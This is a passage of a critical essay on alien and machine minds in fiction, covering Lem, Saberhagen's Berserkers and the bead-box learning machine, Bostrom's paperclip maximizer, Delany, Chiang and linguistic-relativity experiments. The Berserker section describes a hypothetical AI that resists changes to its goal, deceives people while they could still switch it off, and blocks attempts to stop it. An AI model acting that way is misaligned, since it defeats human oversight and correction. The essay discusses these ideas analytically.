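Lem closely observes what people do in that position. They specialize until an expert on symmetriads can barely talk to an expert on the ocean's signals. The most talented researchers leave for other fields, and careful collectors replace them. A foundation offers a prize for getting usable energy out of the ocean, public interest follows scientific fashion, and budgets shrink. After an eruption kills 106 people, including Giese, there are petitions for a thermonuclear attack on the ocean, though nobody understands it. Near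 the end of the book, Kelvin describes an imperfect god who cannot foresee the results of what he makes. Within a minute or two, he and Snaut turn this into a new theory, in which the ocean is such a god in infancy and the visitors were its toys. Kelvin congratulates Snaut and says the theory explains everything, but there is no way to test it.

### Partial answers in *Eden* and *His Master's Voice*

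Lem made the barrier less complete in *Eden* (1959). Six men crash on an unknown planet and find an automatic factory that makes objects, melts them down and makes them again. They also find ditches full of corpses. The inhabitants each have a small upper body growing out of a huge trunk. For most of the novel the men guess at what they have seen, and their guesses are largely wrong because they assume that a factory must make a product and that a killer must have a motive.

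Then one of the inhabitants, a scientist, comes to the ship. He tells the crew, through a computer that translates very roughly, about a failed program to redesign his species and about rulers who deny that any rulers exist. The men understand this fairly well because Earth has had tyrannies too. But they know they are hearing one witness through a bad translator, and they decide not to act because they can't be sure that intervening would help anyone. The aliens in *Eden* seem incomprehensible at first mostly because the visitors lack information, and a conversation supplies some of it.

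*His Master's Voice* (1968) moves the same question to Earth. Scientists working for the American military in the Nevada desert study a stream of neutrinos from space that repeats every few weeks, which they suspect is a letter. The narrator, the mathematician Peter Hogarth, proves that part of it describes something closed in on itself, like an object or a cyclical process. Two teams treat a fragment of the signal as a recipe and produce a strange slime that seems to run on nuclear reactions. Apart from any message it carries, the signal also slightly favors the formation of the large molecules that life needs. One physicist thinks he has found a way to send the energy of an explosion to a distant target. He and Hogarth test it in secret and are relieved to find that it can't be aimed accurately at any strength that would matter.

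So the scientists can use part of the signal, but nobody has deciphered it. They cannot tell whether the slime they made from it is what the senders were describing or something unrelated to their message. Hogarth suspects that the senders deliberately made the signal safe from misuse, which would mean that they were wise and kind. He knows that he believes this partly because he wants it to be true. One of his colleagues has a theory that the signal is natural and had no senders.

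### Winning without thought in *The Invincible*

The aliens in *The Invincible* (1964) defeat a human crew without having a mind. The crew of the cruiser Invincible lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to the cruiser's sister ship, and finds that ship in chaos and its men dead. Before they died, the men had lost their memories and could no longer look after themselves.

The cause is a swarm of tiny metal crystals. Each is harmless on its own, but when something disturbs them, they gather into a cloud and generate a magnetic field strong enough to wipe a brain or a computer. A biologist on the ship suggests that millions of years ago, a ship from another civilization left robots on the planet, and that the robots kept repairing, copying and altering themselves as they competed for energy and materials. Small, simple machines that ran on sunlight and could join forces when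 necessary won because they needed much less of both than large, clever ones. They cleared the land of every other machine and every living thing.

The swarm evolved without any crystal or cloud planning it, simply because machines that happened to have a useful design lasted longer and made more copies. When the crew sends out its most powerful war machine, the cloud wipes the machine's electronic brain, and the men have to destroy the machine themselves. The swarm solves this hard problem with a response already built into it through the failure of countless other designs.

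Rieger rightly considers this a less radical case than *Solaris*, since the swarm's behavior stays partly comprehensible. The two novels also differ in what people fail to understand. Kelvin may be facing a mind whose thoughts he cannot follow, whereas the swarm has no thoughts, and once the biologist has told his story, the crew of the Invincible has no meaning left to find. The critic Fredric Jameson, whom Tembo quotes, says the crew's basic misunderstanding is to project hostility onto things that are not even conscious. The swarm is comprehensible in principle, and largely in practice, but understanding how it works does not make it less deadly. Rohan, the ship's second-in-command, finally walks among the crystals looking for missing men and, no longer thinking of the swarm as an enemy, decides that people should leave the planet alone.

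The solarists can't tell whether the ocean is a mind or a very large version of the swarm. If it is a mind, they are missing its reasons. If it is like the swarm, it has no reasons, and a complete account of its chemistry and history would tell them everything about it. They once debated whether thought could exist without consciousness, which would be a third possibility.

### Golem XIV and the people who wanted to talk

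By contrast, the alien mind in *Golem XIV* explains itself at length. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the full book in 1981. The American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its strategy, but the fourteenth announces that it prefers philosophy and has no interest in strategy. It gives lectures to scientists, telling them that people are only a means of copying the genetic code, not the purpose of evolution.

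Golem speaks excellent English, and its audience can follow much of what it says. But it explains that it has no personality and puts one on to talk to them, as an adult might for a child. It describes minds far above its own, separated by gaps that a mind can cross only by remaking itself, with no guarantee of coming back. Then it goes silent. Nobody knows whether it has broken down or gone on to something it could not have described to them. Golem is a better example of a mind beyond human understanding than the ocean is, because its audience already knows there is a mind to understand. It also reverses the usual order of events, since contact succeeds first and then ends, perhaps because Golem has outgrown it.

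In *Fiasco* (1986), Lem's last novel, the humans outdo the aliens in destructive power. An expedition travels to the planet Quinta, which shows clear signs of an advanced civilization, but its inhabitants do not answer. The space around the planet is full of what appear to be weapons, and the crew concludes that the Quintans are in a cold war and that each side fears what the other might gain from visitors. Their explanation is plausible, but it is also the one that people from twentieth-century Earth would think of.

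The crew in *Fiasco* has travelled an enormous distance hoping to meet someone, and regards silence as a problem to overcome. Each refusal seems to justify more pressure. The crew threatens the Quintans, then breaks up their moon as a demonstration, and debris hits the planet. The crew assumes that the Quintans reason as it does, which really was true of the two crews in Leinster's "First Contact", and it interprets everything the Quintans do as a move in a game, using rules that it made up itself.

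The Quintans finally agree to receive one man. He has to signal the ship at fixed times, or it will attack. He lands, finds nobody who looks like an inhabitant, and becomes so absorbed in searching that he forgets the time. As the ship opens fire, he realizes that the warty mounds around him are the Quintans.

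## Saberhagen's Berserkers and the machine with one purpose, from 1963

A year before Lem's *The Invincible* appeared, the American writer Fred Saberhagen (1930–2007) published a story about a war machine that pursues its one purpose long after its makers have died. Nobody chose a purpose for the metal swarm in Lem's novel. The magazine *Worlds of If* printed Saberhagen's story in January 1963 as "Fortress Ship," a title he never liked, and most readers now know it as *Without a Thought* (1963). He called the machine a Berserker and wrote about Berserkers until 2005.

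The Berserker is left over from a war between two unknown interstellar empires. It is almost as wide as New Jersey, and in two days it can turn the surface of an inhabited planet into a cloud of dust and steam a hundred miles deep. Human ships have blown holes the size of Manhattan in it without stopping it. Its basic command is to destroy every living thing it meets, and everything else it does serves that command. It has learned to be wary and to use human speech. It talks by stringing together syllables recorded from prisoners of both sexes and various ages, so its voice cracks like a teenager's.

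A Berserker can also bargain. It offers a pilot named Del Murray only a delay: "If you play well enough, I will not kill you right away." In "Goodlife" (December 1963), Saberhagen introduced people who serve the Berserkers in return for living a little longer. Sparing a few people serves the machines' purpose of killing everything alive if those people help them kill many more.

The Berserker's builders wanted it to be unpredictable. People in the story think it chooses its battle plans by the random decay of atoms in a block of radioactive material, so that no opponent could predict them even in theory. It sometimes misses a victory as a result. At one point Murray is helpless and an attack would certainly succeed, but the Berserker holds back. It may have been fooled, or it may have put unpredictability ahead of almost everything else. Murray therefore knows the Berserker's goal but can't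 predict its next move.

Saberhagen is less clear about whether the machine is conscious. He describes its "dedicated, unconscious war against life," but a few paragraphs later he says it is "in some electrical way conscious" of its own damage. The publisher of the 1967 collection *Berserker* describes the machines as "self-aware computers more intelligent than any human," while Saberhagen's obituary in The Independent calls them "quasi-sentient." Even if it is conscious, the Berserker of the first story is a good example of a radically alien mind, because it solves hard military problems without any sign of the anger or envy that Wells gave his Martians.

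### A game that tests for a brain

Murray's one-man ship and a larger ship, the *Foxglove*, have to keep the Berserker busy for several hours until a third ship arrives, because two ships have no real chance against it. The Berserker has a weapon that stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning or predicting, and leaves the victim unaware that anything is wrong. The weapon works for about two hours and then has to stay off for about as long. While it is on, Murray sits shackled to his chair and babbles, and Newton, an alien animal like a large dog with an ape's forelegs, works the controls in a memorized sequence. Newton can match a panel of lights to a drawing, but he can't reason abstractly.

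The Berserker then proposes a simplified game of checkers, played by radio. The *Foxglove*'s commander guesses that the machine will watch how well Murray plays while it adjusts the beam, and will attack as soon as his play shows that his brain has stopped working.

Murray first plans to draw each position Newton could face on its own card, with an arrow showing the best move. Newton would only have to find the right card and copy the move. But this system would play perfectly from the first game and always make the same move in the same position. The commander points out that a person makes mistakes, changes strategy and gets better with practice. Newton therefore has to start badly and improve, while nobody on the ship can learn the game.

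Murray solves this with a couple of hundred small boxes and some colored beads, which are Newton's favorite toys. Each box has one position drawn on its lid, with an arrow of a different color for each possible move. Newton finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking, and makes the move of that color. He leaves the bead out until the game is over. If he loses, he throws away all the beads he used in that game. The Berserker wins the first four games. Some of the next games are draws, and eventually all of them are. The third ship arrives five minutes late, and the humans destroy the Berserker.

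Skulls in the Stars' *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker* (2017) calls this basically a story about a Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine can think by whether its conversation passes for a person's. In Saberhagen's version the machine is the judge, and either a human or a working computer on Murray's ship could pass.

### How the boxes learn

Murray says each box started with six beads of each color. Suppose one box has three colors, so eighteen beads, and the orange move always loses while the other two never do. The first time a game reaches this position, the chance of drawing orange is six in eighteen, or one in three. Each time Newton draws orange he loses, and one orange bead goes in the trash.

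| Orange beads left | Beads in the box | Chance of drawing orange | Average number of visits until the next orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 33% | 3 |
| 5 | 17 | 29% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 14% | 7 |
| 1 | 13 | 8% | 13 |
| 0 | 12 | 0% | never |

The bad move becomes rarer and then disappears, but the last few beads take a long time to go. On average, games would have to reach this one position about 35 times before the box had no orange left. Saberhagen's boxes learn faster than they should. After a match of about two hours, Murray shows the commander a box from the fourth move with no orange beads in it, so at least six lost games must have reached that position. Saberhagen mentions only seven defeats in the whole match, though he skips over parts of it.

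They can also unlearn good moves. Newton throws away every bead he used in a lost game, including those for sound moves. Suppose blue is a good move, but Newton loses half the games in which he plays it because his later boxes are still full of bad beads. He has a one in 64 chance of losing the first six games in which he draws blue, and he would then never play blue from that position again. With only one blue bead, he would have an even chance of losing the move the first time he tried it, which is a good reason to start with six. Losing only some of the good beads also does harm. If three orange beads and three good ones have gone, the chance of drawing orange is three in twelve, or 25 percent, instead of the 20 percent in the table.

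Murray's system never puts a bead back. If Newton kept losing half his games after playing blue, the blue beads would eventually run out. The system works only if the later boxes improve before the earlier ones have lost their good moves.

It also needs a strong opponent. Newton loses a bead for a bad move only when the Berserker takes advantage of it, so the Berserker's good play trains the boxes that are deceiving it.

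### Matchboxes in Edinburgh and *Scientific American*

Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh who became an AI researcher, had built a machine like this out of matchboxes. MENACE, which he described in print in 1961, played tic-tac-toe and always moved first. Michie (1963) explains in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* that it had one box for each of 287 positions. After a defeat, Michie removed the bead the machine had played from each box used in that game, as Newton does. But after a draw he added one bead of the same color to each of those boxes, and after a win he added three.

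Michie also put more beads in the boxes for early moves. Each color had four beads in the opening box, three in the boxes for the machine's second move, then two, then one. The machine's last move before a defeat is more likely to be the mistake than its first, so each defeat should change the late boxes more. When he simulated the machine on a computer, its play improved but never became infallible. He blamed overly strong rewards and punishments, which led it to "premature conclusions."

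Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for *Scientific American*, brought MENACE to a much larger audience in his column *How to build a game-learning machine* (1962). He reported that in Michie's first tournament of 220 games, the machine was drawing consistently after the twentieth. Gardner also designed an easier version for his readers, which used 24 boxes and played hexapawn, a game with three pawns a side on a nine-square board. It began with one bead for each possible move, lost eleven of its first 36 games, and played perfectly after that.

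Gardner's rule avoids the problem with Murray's. After a defeat, his robot removes only the bead for its last move, which was a bad move because it let the opponent win at once. If a box is empty, every move from that position loses, so the robot resigns and removes the bead for the move that led there. It works backward from the end of the game in this way and never discards a good move.

Saberhagen very probably read this column. A post on the US Chess forum, *Chess-Learning Machine*, dates it to March 1962, and Saberhagen (1977), in *The Berserker Story*, recalled working on his story in early summer 1962. The two texts also share some odd details. Gardner wrote that readers could build a matchbox machine for a small version of checkers but not for chess, even on the smallest usable board. Murray plays a small version of checkers and is glad that the Berserker didn't want chess, because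 he "could never have rigged that up." Gardner mentioned that a machine guided by radioactive decay would be unpredictable even in principle, as the Berserker is. He began the column with an old story about a chess-playing robot that strangles its inventor.

However, no known document confirms the debt. In his 1977 essay, Saberhagen describes the boxes and beads without naming Gardner or Michie, and in his introduction *The Berserker Series* (1980) he says only that he had an idea for "a clever way of constructing a game-playing computer." He comes closest to an acknowledgment in the story, where Murray admits that the basic idea is "a couple of centuries old."

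### Competence without understanding

Nobody on Murray's ship understands the game during play. Newton matches pictures, the boxes hold beads, and Murray can't follow a thought to its end. The play still improves, which disproves the assumption behind the Berserker's test, that only a working brain can learn.

Murray supplied the rules when he drew the positions and the arrows, and losing games then eliminated the bad moves. Someone could still object that he did the thinking beforehand, but a better objection is that the boxes can do nothing else. A couple of hundred boxes cover one tiny game, and even a reduced form of chess would need far too many. Both opponents in Saberhagen's story may be mindless, but only the boxes would work if someone built them. The Berserker can fight, talk and set traps, and a reader who accepts that beads can learn checkers without a mind may still doubt that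 anything could do all that without one.

### An afterthought and its predecessors

Saberhagen invented the Berserker almost by accident. In his 1977 essay, he recalled being well into the story before noticing that it had no villain, although his hero was due to destroy one on the next-to-last page. He typed a new opening paragraph without much thought. Rand, in *Simply Fred Saberhagen*, quotes him as saying that for that story it "really didn't matter that much what it was." Frederik Pohl, who bought the story, liked the ship better than the checkers and asked for more. In later stories, the Berserkers have secret automated bases where they repair and improve themselves and build others.

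Two stories from 1948 had similar machines. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* names Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense," in which a ship left over from an ancient interstellar war is programmed to wipe out organic life. The other is Arthur C. Clarke's "Against the Fall of Night," whose Mad Mind is a bodiless artificial intelligence that seems unable to tolerate even matter. Saberhagen conceded that Sturgeon had probably used the idea first, but said he hadn't known of any earlier use when he wrote his own story.

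Machines like the later Berserkers offer one answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations when the galaxy has so many stars and life has had so long to arise. According to the Berserker hypothesis, named after Saberhagen's stories, self-copying machines have killed the other civilizations or frightened them into silence. A single war that released such machines would be enough, because they could spread across the whole galaxy. It is about a hundred thousand light-years across, so machines traveling at one percent of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, less than a thousandth of its age. Stopping to build copies would slow them down, but they would still have plenty of time.

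Our existence counts against this answer. Earth has had life for more than three billion years, and a machine with the Berserkers' command should have sterilized it when it held only bacteria. The hypothesis works better if the machines attack only certain kinds of life. In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), which the encyclopedia lists among the Berserkers' descendants, machines send out a signal that erases any intelligence able to understand it, which would leave bacteria unharmed.

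### Berserkers and paperclips

The paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only final goal. Bostrom (2003) used the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a conference in Baden-Baden that summer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who later did much to popularize worries about AI, had mentioned an intelligence devoted to making paperclips on a mailing list on March 11 that year. Bostrom presumably wrote his paper some months before the conference, so it's unclear who thought of the idea first. Yudkowsky believes he posted it even earlier, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message, which nobody seems to have done.

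The Berserker and the paperclip maximizer each have one fixed final goal, and both illustrate the orthogonality thesis, since neither becomes kinder by becoming more capable. Bostrom explains that such a machine would resist changes to its goal because it would judge them by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer would resist coming to care about poetry because it would then make fewer paperclips, and a Berserker would resist coming to love living things because it would then kill fewer of them. Bostrom limits this argument to minds with a clearly defined top goal, which humans may not have but Saberhagen's machine does.

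Both machines would also repair themselves, because damage would make them worse at killing people or making paperclips. Both would deceive when it helped. The Berserker disguises a test as a game, and a paperclip maximizer would benefit from seeming harmless while people could still switch it off.

But the Berserker's builders made it to kill, whereas a paperclip maximizer would kill as a side effect. According to the LessWrong Wiki, it would destroy us by using up resources, without any malice. A Berserker would leave a dead planet alone, and would have nothing left to do if it ever killed all life, but a paperclip maximizer would use the dead planet as material too. Bostrom imagines it converting the Earth and then more and more of space into factories.

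Bostrom's example also broadens the warning a reader might take from Saberhagen, which is not to build machines that kill. Bostrom's programmers mean well, but their mistake in designing the goal makes the machine dangerous anyway. The Berserkers' builders may have made a similar mistake. They presumably wanted to defeat one enemy, but their command covered everything alive, including themselves. According to Skulls in the Stars, the weapons followed their programming "to the letter" and eliminated both sides.

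Saberhagen also leaves humans more hope than Bostrom does. His humans are often clever enough to win, like the heroes Campbell preferred, and the Berserkers have weaknesses that a man can exploit using beads. Bostrom's AI outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, so he expects it could block any attempt to stop it.

There is no documented link between the two. Bostrom's list of references contains no fiction. He mentions self-copying space probes, but names them after the mathematician John von Neumann. In the mailing-list discussion of March 2003, Yudkowsky's example of a hostile and unfeeling machine was AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with limited computing time. Either man could have known the Berserkers, which were famous by then, but likeness alone is poor evidence of borrowing. Saberhagen reinvented Sturgeon's machine without knowing it, and Norman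 Spinrad disputes the common belief that "The Doomsday Machine," his 1967 *Star Trek* episode about a planet-eating weapon, came from Saberhagen. The evidence that Saberhagen borrowed from Gardner is much better, because both the dates and the small details fit.

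## Minds shaped by language and by time: Delany in 1966 and Chiang in 1998

In *Babel-17* (1966), a novel by the American writer Samuel R. Delany, and *Story of Your Life* (1998), by Ted Chiang, learning a new language changes the learner's mind. In each, a human linguist studies a strange language until she starts to think as its speakers do. The scientists in Lem's *Solaris* never manage this, and Saberhagen's Berserker learns human speech without changing its goal.

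Both stories depend on linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the language people speak affects how they think. In its weak form, language influences thought, but speakers can overcome the influence. In its strong form, language determines what they can think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* illustrates the difference with Greek, which has separate words for light and dark blue and no word for blue in general. In one experiment, Greek speakers sorted the two colors faster, which fits the weak form. English speakers can still see the difference, so the strong form fails in this case.

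People often call this the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, though Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf never stated one together. Sapir was a leading expert on Native American languages who taught at Yale, and Whorf was a fire prevention engineer who took his classes. The linguist Harry Hoijer coined the name in 1954, after both men had died, in a paper where he never quite defined the hypothesis. Sapir connected differences between languages with differences in thinking. Whorf presented linguistic relativity as something linguists had already discovered, and wrote that "inexorable laws of pattern" in a person's language control the forms of his thoughts, which sounds like the strong form. Whorf thought grammar mattered more than vocabulary, because a speaker cannot avoid the distinctions that grammar requires.

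### A language without "I"

In *Babel-17* the Alliance is at war with the Invaders, and saboteurs keep striking its bases. Each attack coincides with radio messages that the military thinks are in code. Rydra Wong, a poet and linguist, realizes that the supposed code is a language and sets out with a starship crew to learn it.

Babel-17 is extremely compact. Pistelli (2019), in *Samuel R. Delany, Babel-17*, describes its words as "vast idea complexes" that make Rydra's thinking nearly superhuman. When she wakes up tied down by a web, the Babel-17 name for it also describes how its threads pull on one another, so she sees at once where it is weakest and breaks free there. Real notations can do something similar on a smaller scale. For example, multiplying 47 by 36 is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones.

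Babel-17 works as a weapon because it has no word for "I," so someone thinking in it cannot step back and ask, "Should I be doing this?" Its vocabulary also contains judgments. Its name for the Alliance means roughly "one who has invaded," so to a person thinking in Babel-17, attacking the Alliance seems reasonable, and so does hiding the attack from herself afterward. Rydra, a gifted Alliance linguist, studies the language out of curiosity and eventually learns that it has led her to sabotage her own ship, without any bribery or persuasion by the Invaders.

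On a pirate ship, Rydra meets the Butcher, a violent convict with no memory of his past, who never says "I" or "you." According to SciFi Mind's *Communicating Feelings in Samuel R. Delany's Babel-17*, she works out that he slams a fist into his hand because he lacks words for these ideas. She teaches him both words, but at first he takes them for names. Rydra calls herself "I" and him "you," so he calls her "I" and himself "you." Some small children make the same mistake, which is sensible because most words don't change what they refer to when a different person speaks. Pistelli considers this the moral center of the book, since the two words express both being a person and relating to another.

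According to EBSCO's *Babel-17*, the Butcher's real name is Nyles Ver Dorco. He was an Alliance agent until the Invaders captured him, erased his memory and left him with Babel-17. Rydra later repairs the language, renames it Babel-18 and expects to end the war with it.

*Language Warfare and the Brain as Computer Babel 17* (2019), a column on the novel's linguistics, finds that Delany "veers slightly into linguistic relativism." That is an understatement, because the plot depends on the strong form of relativity. Rydra declares that "language is thought." The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, lists that claim among the banal versions of relativity. It is true if "language" loosely means any kind of meaning, but then it has no implications for someone who lacks a particular word.

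The Butcher's lessons are evidence against the strong form. If he could not think about himself without the word "I," he would have nothing to attach the word to when Rydra taught it to him. The fist in his palm suggests that he already had something to express. The sabotage raises a similar problem, since a person who hides her actions from herself must somehow keep track of who must not find out. Delany is more convincing about a milder idea, that a mind can be quick and capable while rarely examining itself. Peter Watts took this idea much further in *Blindsight*.

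### Writing a sentence all at once

In Chiang's story, 112 devices like large mirrors appear around the world, and people can see and talk to aliens through them. The American army assigns the linguist Louise Banks and the physicist Gary Donnelly to one of the devices. Gary calls the aliens heptapods, because each has a barrel-shaped body on seven limbs. Seven eyes ring the top, so a heptapod has no front and never needs to turn around.

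Louise finds their speech, which she calls Heptapod A, peculiar but learnable. Its word order is free, and its speakers readily nest clauses inside one another, as in "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died."

Their writing, Heptapod B, is a separate language that does not represent speech. Louise compares it to the circle with a diagonal line that means "not allowed," which people can understand without putting it into words. A heptapod writes a sentence by joining signs into one large design, turning and bending them to show how they are related. If the signs for "heptapod" and "hear" meet with their strokes parallel, the heptapod is hearing something. If the strokes are perpendicular, something is hearing the heptapod. Changing the curve of certain strokes turns "hear" into "hear clearly," and the same change turns "see" into "see clearly."

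Louise then watches a recording of a heptapod writing about its planet's two moons, its atmosphere and its oceans. The first stroke forms part of the signs for oxygen and ocean and part of the comparison between the moons. The heptapod must have known how the whole sentence would look before making a mark. No human could plan such a design at the speed of conversation. But a fast enough planner could work out the sentence step by step before starting to write, so the recording doesn't yet show an unusual experience of time.

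### The fastest way into the water

The physicists have less luck than the linguists. The heptapods follow arithmetic, but algebra, geometry and even simple ideas such as acceleration get nowhere. The breakthrough comes with Fermat's principle of least time, which normally requires advanced calculus. It states that light going from one point to another takes the path that needs the least time. (Strictly, a slight change to the path must make almost no difference to the time, the same condition that applied to the action of Stapledon's stars.)

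Suppose a lamp hangs 3 meters above a pool. A coin lies on the bottom, 4 meters below the surface and 7 meters to the side of the lamp. Light travels about 0.3 meters per nanosecond in air and 0.225 in water. It goes straight within each material, so the only unknown is the distance from the point directly under the lamp to where the light crosses the surface.

| Crossing point | Distance in air | Distance in water | Total distance | Total time |
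|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m (straight line) | 4.24 m | 5.66 m | 9.90 m | 39.28 ns |
| 3.5 m | 4.61 m | 5.32 m | 9.92 m | 38.99 ns |
| 4 m | 5.00 m | 5.00 m | 10.00 m | 38.89 ns |
| 4.5 m | 5.41 m | 4.72 m | 10.13 m | 38.99 ns |
| 5 m | 5.83 m | 4.47 m | 10.30 m | 39.31 ns |

Light takes the route through the 4-meter mark because it is the fastest. The straight line is the shortest route, but too much of it is in the water, where light travels more slowly. Crossing at the 5-meter mark shortens the underwater part, but the extra distance through the air adds more time than this saves.

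The ordinary law of refraction gives the same answer without mentioning the coin. A wave that meets the water at a slant enters it on one side first. That side slows down first, so the wave swings around. The law relates the two angles, measured from the vertical:

sine of the angle in air ÷ sine of the angle in water = speed in air ÷ speed in water

A ray that leaves the lamp for the 4-meter mark moves 4 meters sideways over 5 meters of travel, so the sine of its angle is 4/5. Light's speeds in air and water are in the ratio 4 to 3, so the sine in water must be 3/5. Over its next 5 meters, the ray therefore moves 3 meters sideways and 4 meters down, which brings it to 7 meters sideways in total, where it hits the coin.

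This works for any lamp and coin. If the crossing point moves one centimeter farther from the lamp, the path in air gets 0.8 centimeters longer, which adds about 0.027 nanoseconds. The path in water gets 0.6 centimeters shorter, which cuts about 0.027 nanoseconds. On the fastest path the two changes must cancel, since otherwise a small shift would make the trip faster. Each change in time is the one-centimeter shift multiplied by the sine of an angle and divided by a speed, so setting the two equal gives the law of refraction.

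### Two descriptions of one world

Physicists can restate almost every law in the form of Fermat's principle. The heptapods find these versions simple but need what Gary calls "highly weird" mathematics to define velocity. The human physicists prove that the two systems of physics are equivalent.

Over dinner Gary remarks that the principle makes light sound as if it had a goal. To pick the fastest route, a ray would have to know its destination before setting off, which reminds Louise of the heptapod's first stroke. She decides that people experience events one after another and connect them as causes and effects, while heptapods experience the same events all at once and see a purpose in the whole. Emory ScholarBlogs' *Story of Your Life* (2024) compares a heptapod's life to the ray of light, because its end is given and the life is the best path to it.

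As Louise becomes fluent in Heptapod B, she begins to think in its designs, with premises and conclusions present together in no order. Then she starts to remember things that have not happened yet. Her new memories cover about fifty years, from her first meetings with the heptapods to her death. Most of the time she still lives from moment to moment and only her memory has changed, but occasionally she experiences all fifty years at once. She doesn't think she will ever see the world quite as a heptapod does.

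The physics offers less support for this than Louise thinks. Light needs no foresight, because a lamp shines in all directions and the ray that passes through the 4-meter mark is the one that hits the coin. Quantum mechanics also explains the least time without foresight. Every possible path contributes to where the light arrives, and the contributions cancel except near the path where small changes in route hardly affect the travel time. Chiang explains in his story notes, reprinted in Gwern's *'Story Of Your Life' Is Not A Time-Travel Story*, that he left out the quantum explanation because he preferred the "metaphoric possibilities" of the older physics.

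Fermat's principle also can't reveal an unknown future, because it finds the route between two known points and so works only for someone who already knows where the coin is. Gary learns to use the heptapods' physics but gives up on their writing, and he goes on living in the present, while Louise gives up on the mathematics, learns the writing and comes to remember the future. Real physicists use such principles too, without gaining any memory of the future. In the plot, then, the change comes from the language, and the effect is far stronger than any Whorf proposed. Chiang also has to ignore how memory works in any brain we know of, where only past events leave physical traces.

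Chiang shows convincingly that two species could have very different ideas of what is simple and still both be right. Each species' physics predicts the same path for a ray of light, so they can compare results and translate, even if neither finds the other's approach natural.

### Choosing what has already happened

Louise addresses the story to her daughter, who will die at twenty-five in a climbing accident. Louise knows this before the child is conceived, and at the end she agrees to have her.

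To consider the problem, she imagines a Book of Ages that records everything, including the future. A woman reads in it that she will bet a hundred dollars on a horse later that day and win. Being contrary, she decides not to bet. The book cannot be wrong, but nothing forces her to bet. The usual conclusion is that no such book could exist, or that nobody could be allowed to read it.

Louise suggests another possibility, that knowing the future might make a person feel she ought to carry it out. This removes the contradiction. A contrary reader does the opposite of what she reads, so no entry she reads about whether she will bet can be true. If a reader instead does whatever she reads, either entry would come true, but then her willingness cannot explain why the book contains one future and not the other.

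Heptapods know every conversation in advance and still take part. Louise compares this to a wedding, where everyone knows what the minister will say but the couple aren't married until he says it. Her daughter wants to hear a story she already knows and objects when Louise changes it.

In an interview that Gwern quotes, Chiang agreed that Louise has no real choice but said that nobody is forcing her against her will, and that she accepts the bad with the good. That is true when she buys a salad bowl that she knows will one day cut her daughter's forehead, but it is harder to accept for the climbing accident. Most parents who knew the date of such an accident would do almost anything to prevent it, yet Louise never gives a warning. For the story to be consistent, Heptapod B has to change what she is willing to do as well as what she knows. The heptapods' calm acceptance may be a bigger difference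 from human psychology than their experience of time.

Gwern argues that readers who see precognition in "Story of Your Life" have misunderstood it, and that Chiang was describing another way of thinking about a fixed history. He is right that no one in the story uses knowledge of the future to change anything. But Louise says plainly that she knows the future, and it's hard to read her memories of an unborn daughter any other way.

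Unlike Chiang's story, Denis Villeneuve's film *Arrival* (2016) lets her use her knowledge of the future. She prevents a war by telephoning a Chinese general and repeating what he will tell her at a party months later. Her daughter dies of an incurable disease, which a warning could not prevent, so the film avoids the story's hardest question. Ploughshares' *ARRIVAL and the False Dichotomy of Free Will vs Determinism* names free will among the themes lost in the adaptation.

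### What language does to real speakers

Whorf's most famous example also concerned time. He claimed that the Hopi language of Arizona had no words or grammatical forms that referred directly to time, and that its speakers had no sense of time as a smooth flow from future to past. He got most of his information from one Hopi speaker living in Manhattan. In another paper written around 1936, he himself described Hopi as having a future tense.

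The popular claim that the Hopi have no concept of time is false. The linguist Ekkehart Malotki spent four years researching on the Hopi reservation, and in 1983 he published some 600 pages on how Hopi speakers talk about time. He gave hundreds of examples, including words for days, ways of counting them and a verb ending for the future. Some scholars think Whorf meant something subtler, perhaps that the Hopi do not treat stretches of time as things to be counted.

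Experiments on color have produced better evidence, though not as good as it first seemed. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue, *goluboy*, and darker blue, *siniy*. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed people three blue squares and asked which of the bottom two matched the top one. They analyzed results from 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers. When the shades were close, the Russian speakers took an average of 1,164 milliseconds to answer if the bottom squares had different Russian names and 1,288 if they had the same name. The English speakers showed no such difference.

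The Russian speakers lost this 124-millisecond advantage when they had to silently rehearse a string of digits, but kept it when they had to remember a pattern of squares. They apparently could not use the color names to compare colors while rehearsing digits, so the advantage presumably came from the names rather than from any difference in their eyes.

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes repeated the task in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (2020), with 17 Russian speakers and 18 others, showing each pair of colors 40 times instead of 4. They found no advantage at the boundary between the two blues. Their equipment could not display five of the original twenty shades, and most of their Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states. But a preregistered second experiment in Moscow also found no advantage between the blues. It did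 find one between light blue and green, so the method could detect such an effect.

Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original result came partly from dark shades being harder to tell apart, which would slow a group that was already slower. In their first experiment, Russian speakers still separated the two blues more sharply when they had to name them.

More recent work has also found small effects that depend on the task. English speakers usually describe time as a length ("a long night"), while Greek speakers talk about "a big night" or "much time". In *The long and small of it*, Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues (2025) asked both groups to estimate durations without using words, and found that irrelevant information affected the two groups' estimates to different degrees. Brand, Preininger and colleagues, in *Feminine fox, not so feminine box*, describe the evidence on grammatical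 gender as highly dependent on the task and context. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* concludes that the most basic ideas of objects and events are the same across languages, but that differences can appear when people can use inner speech.

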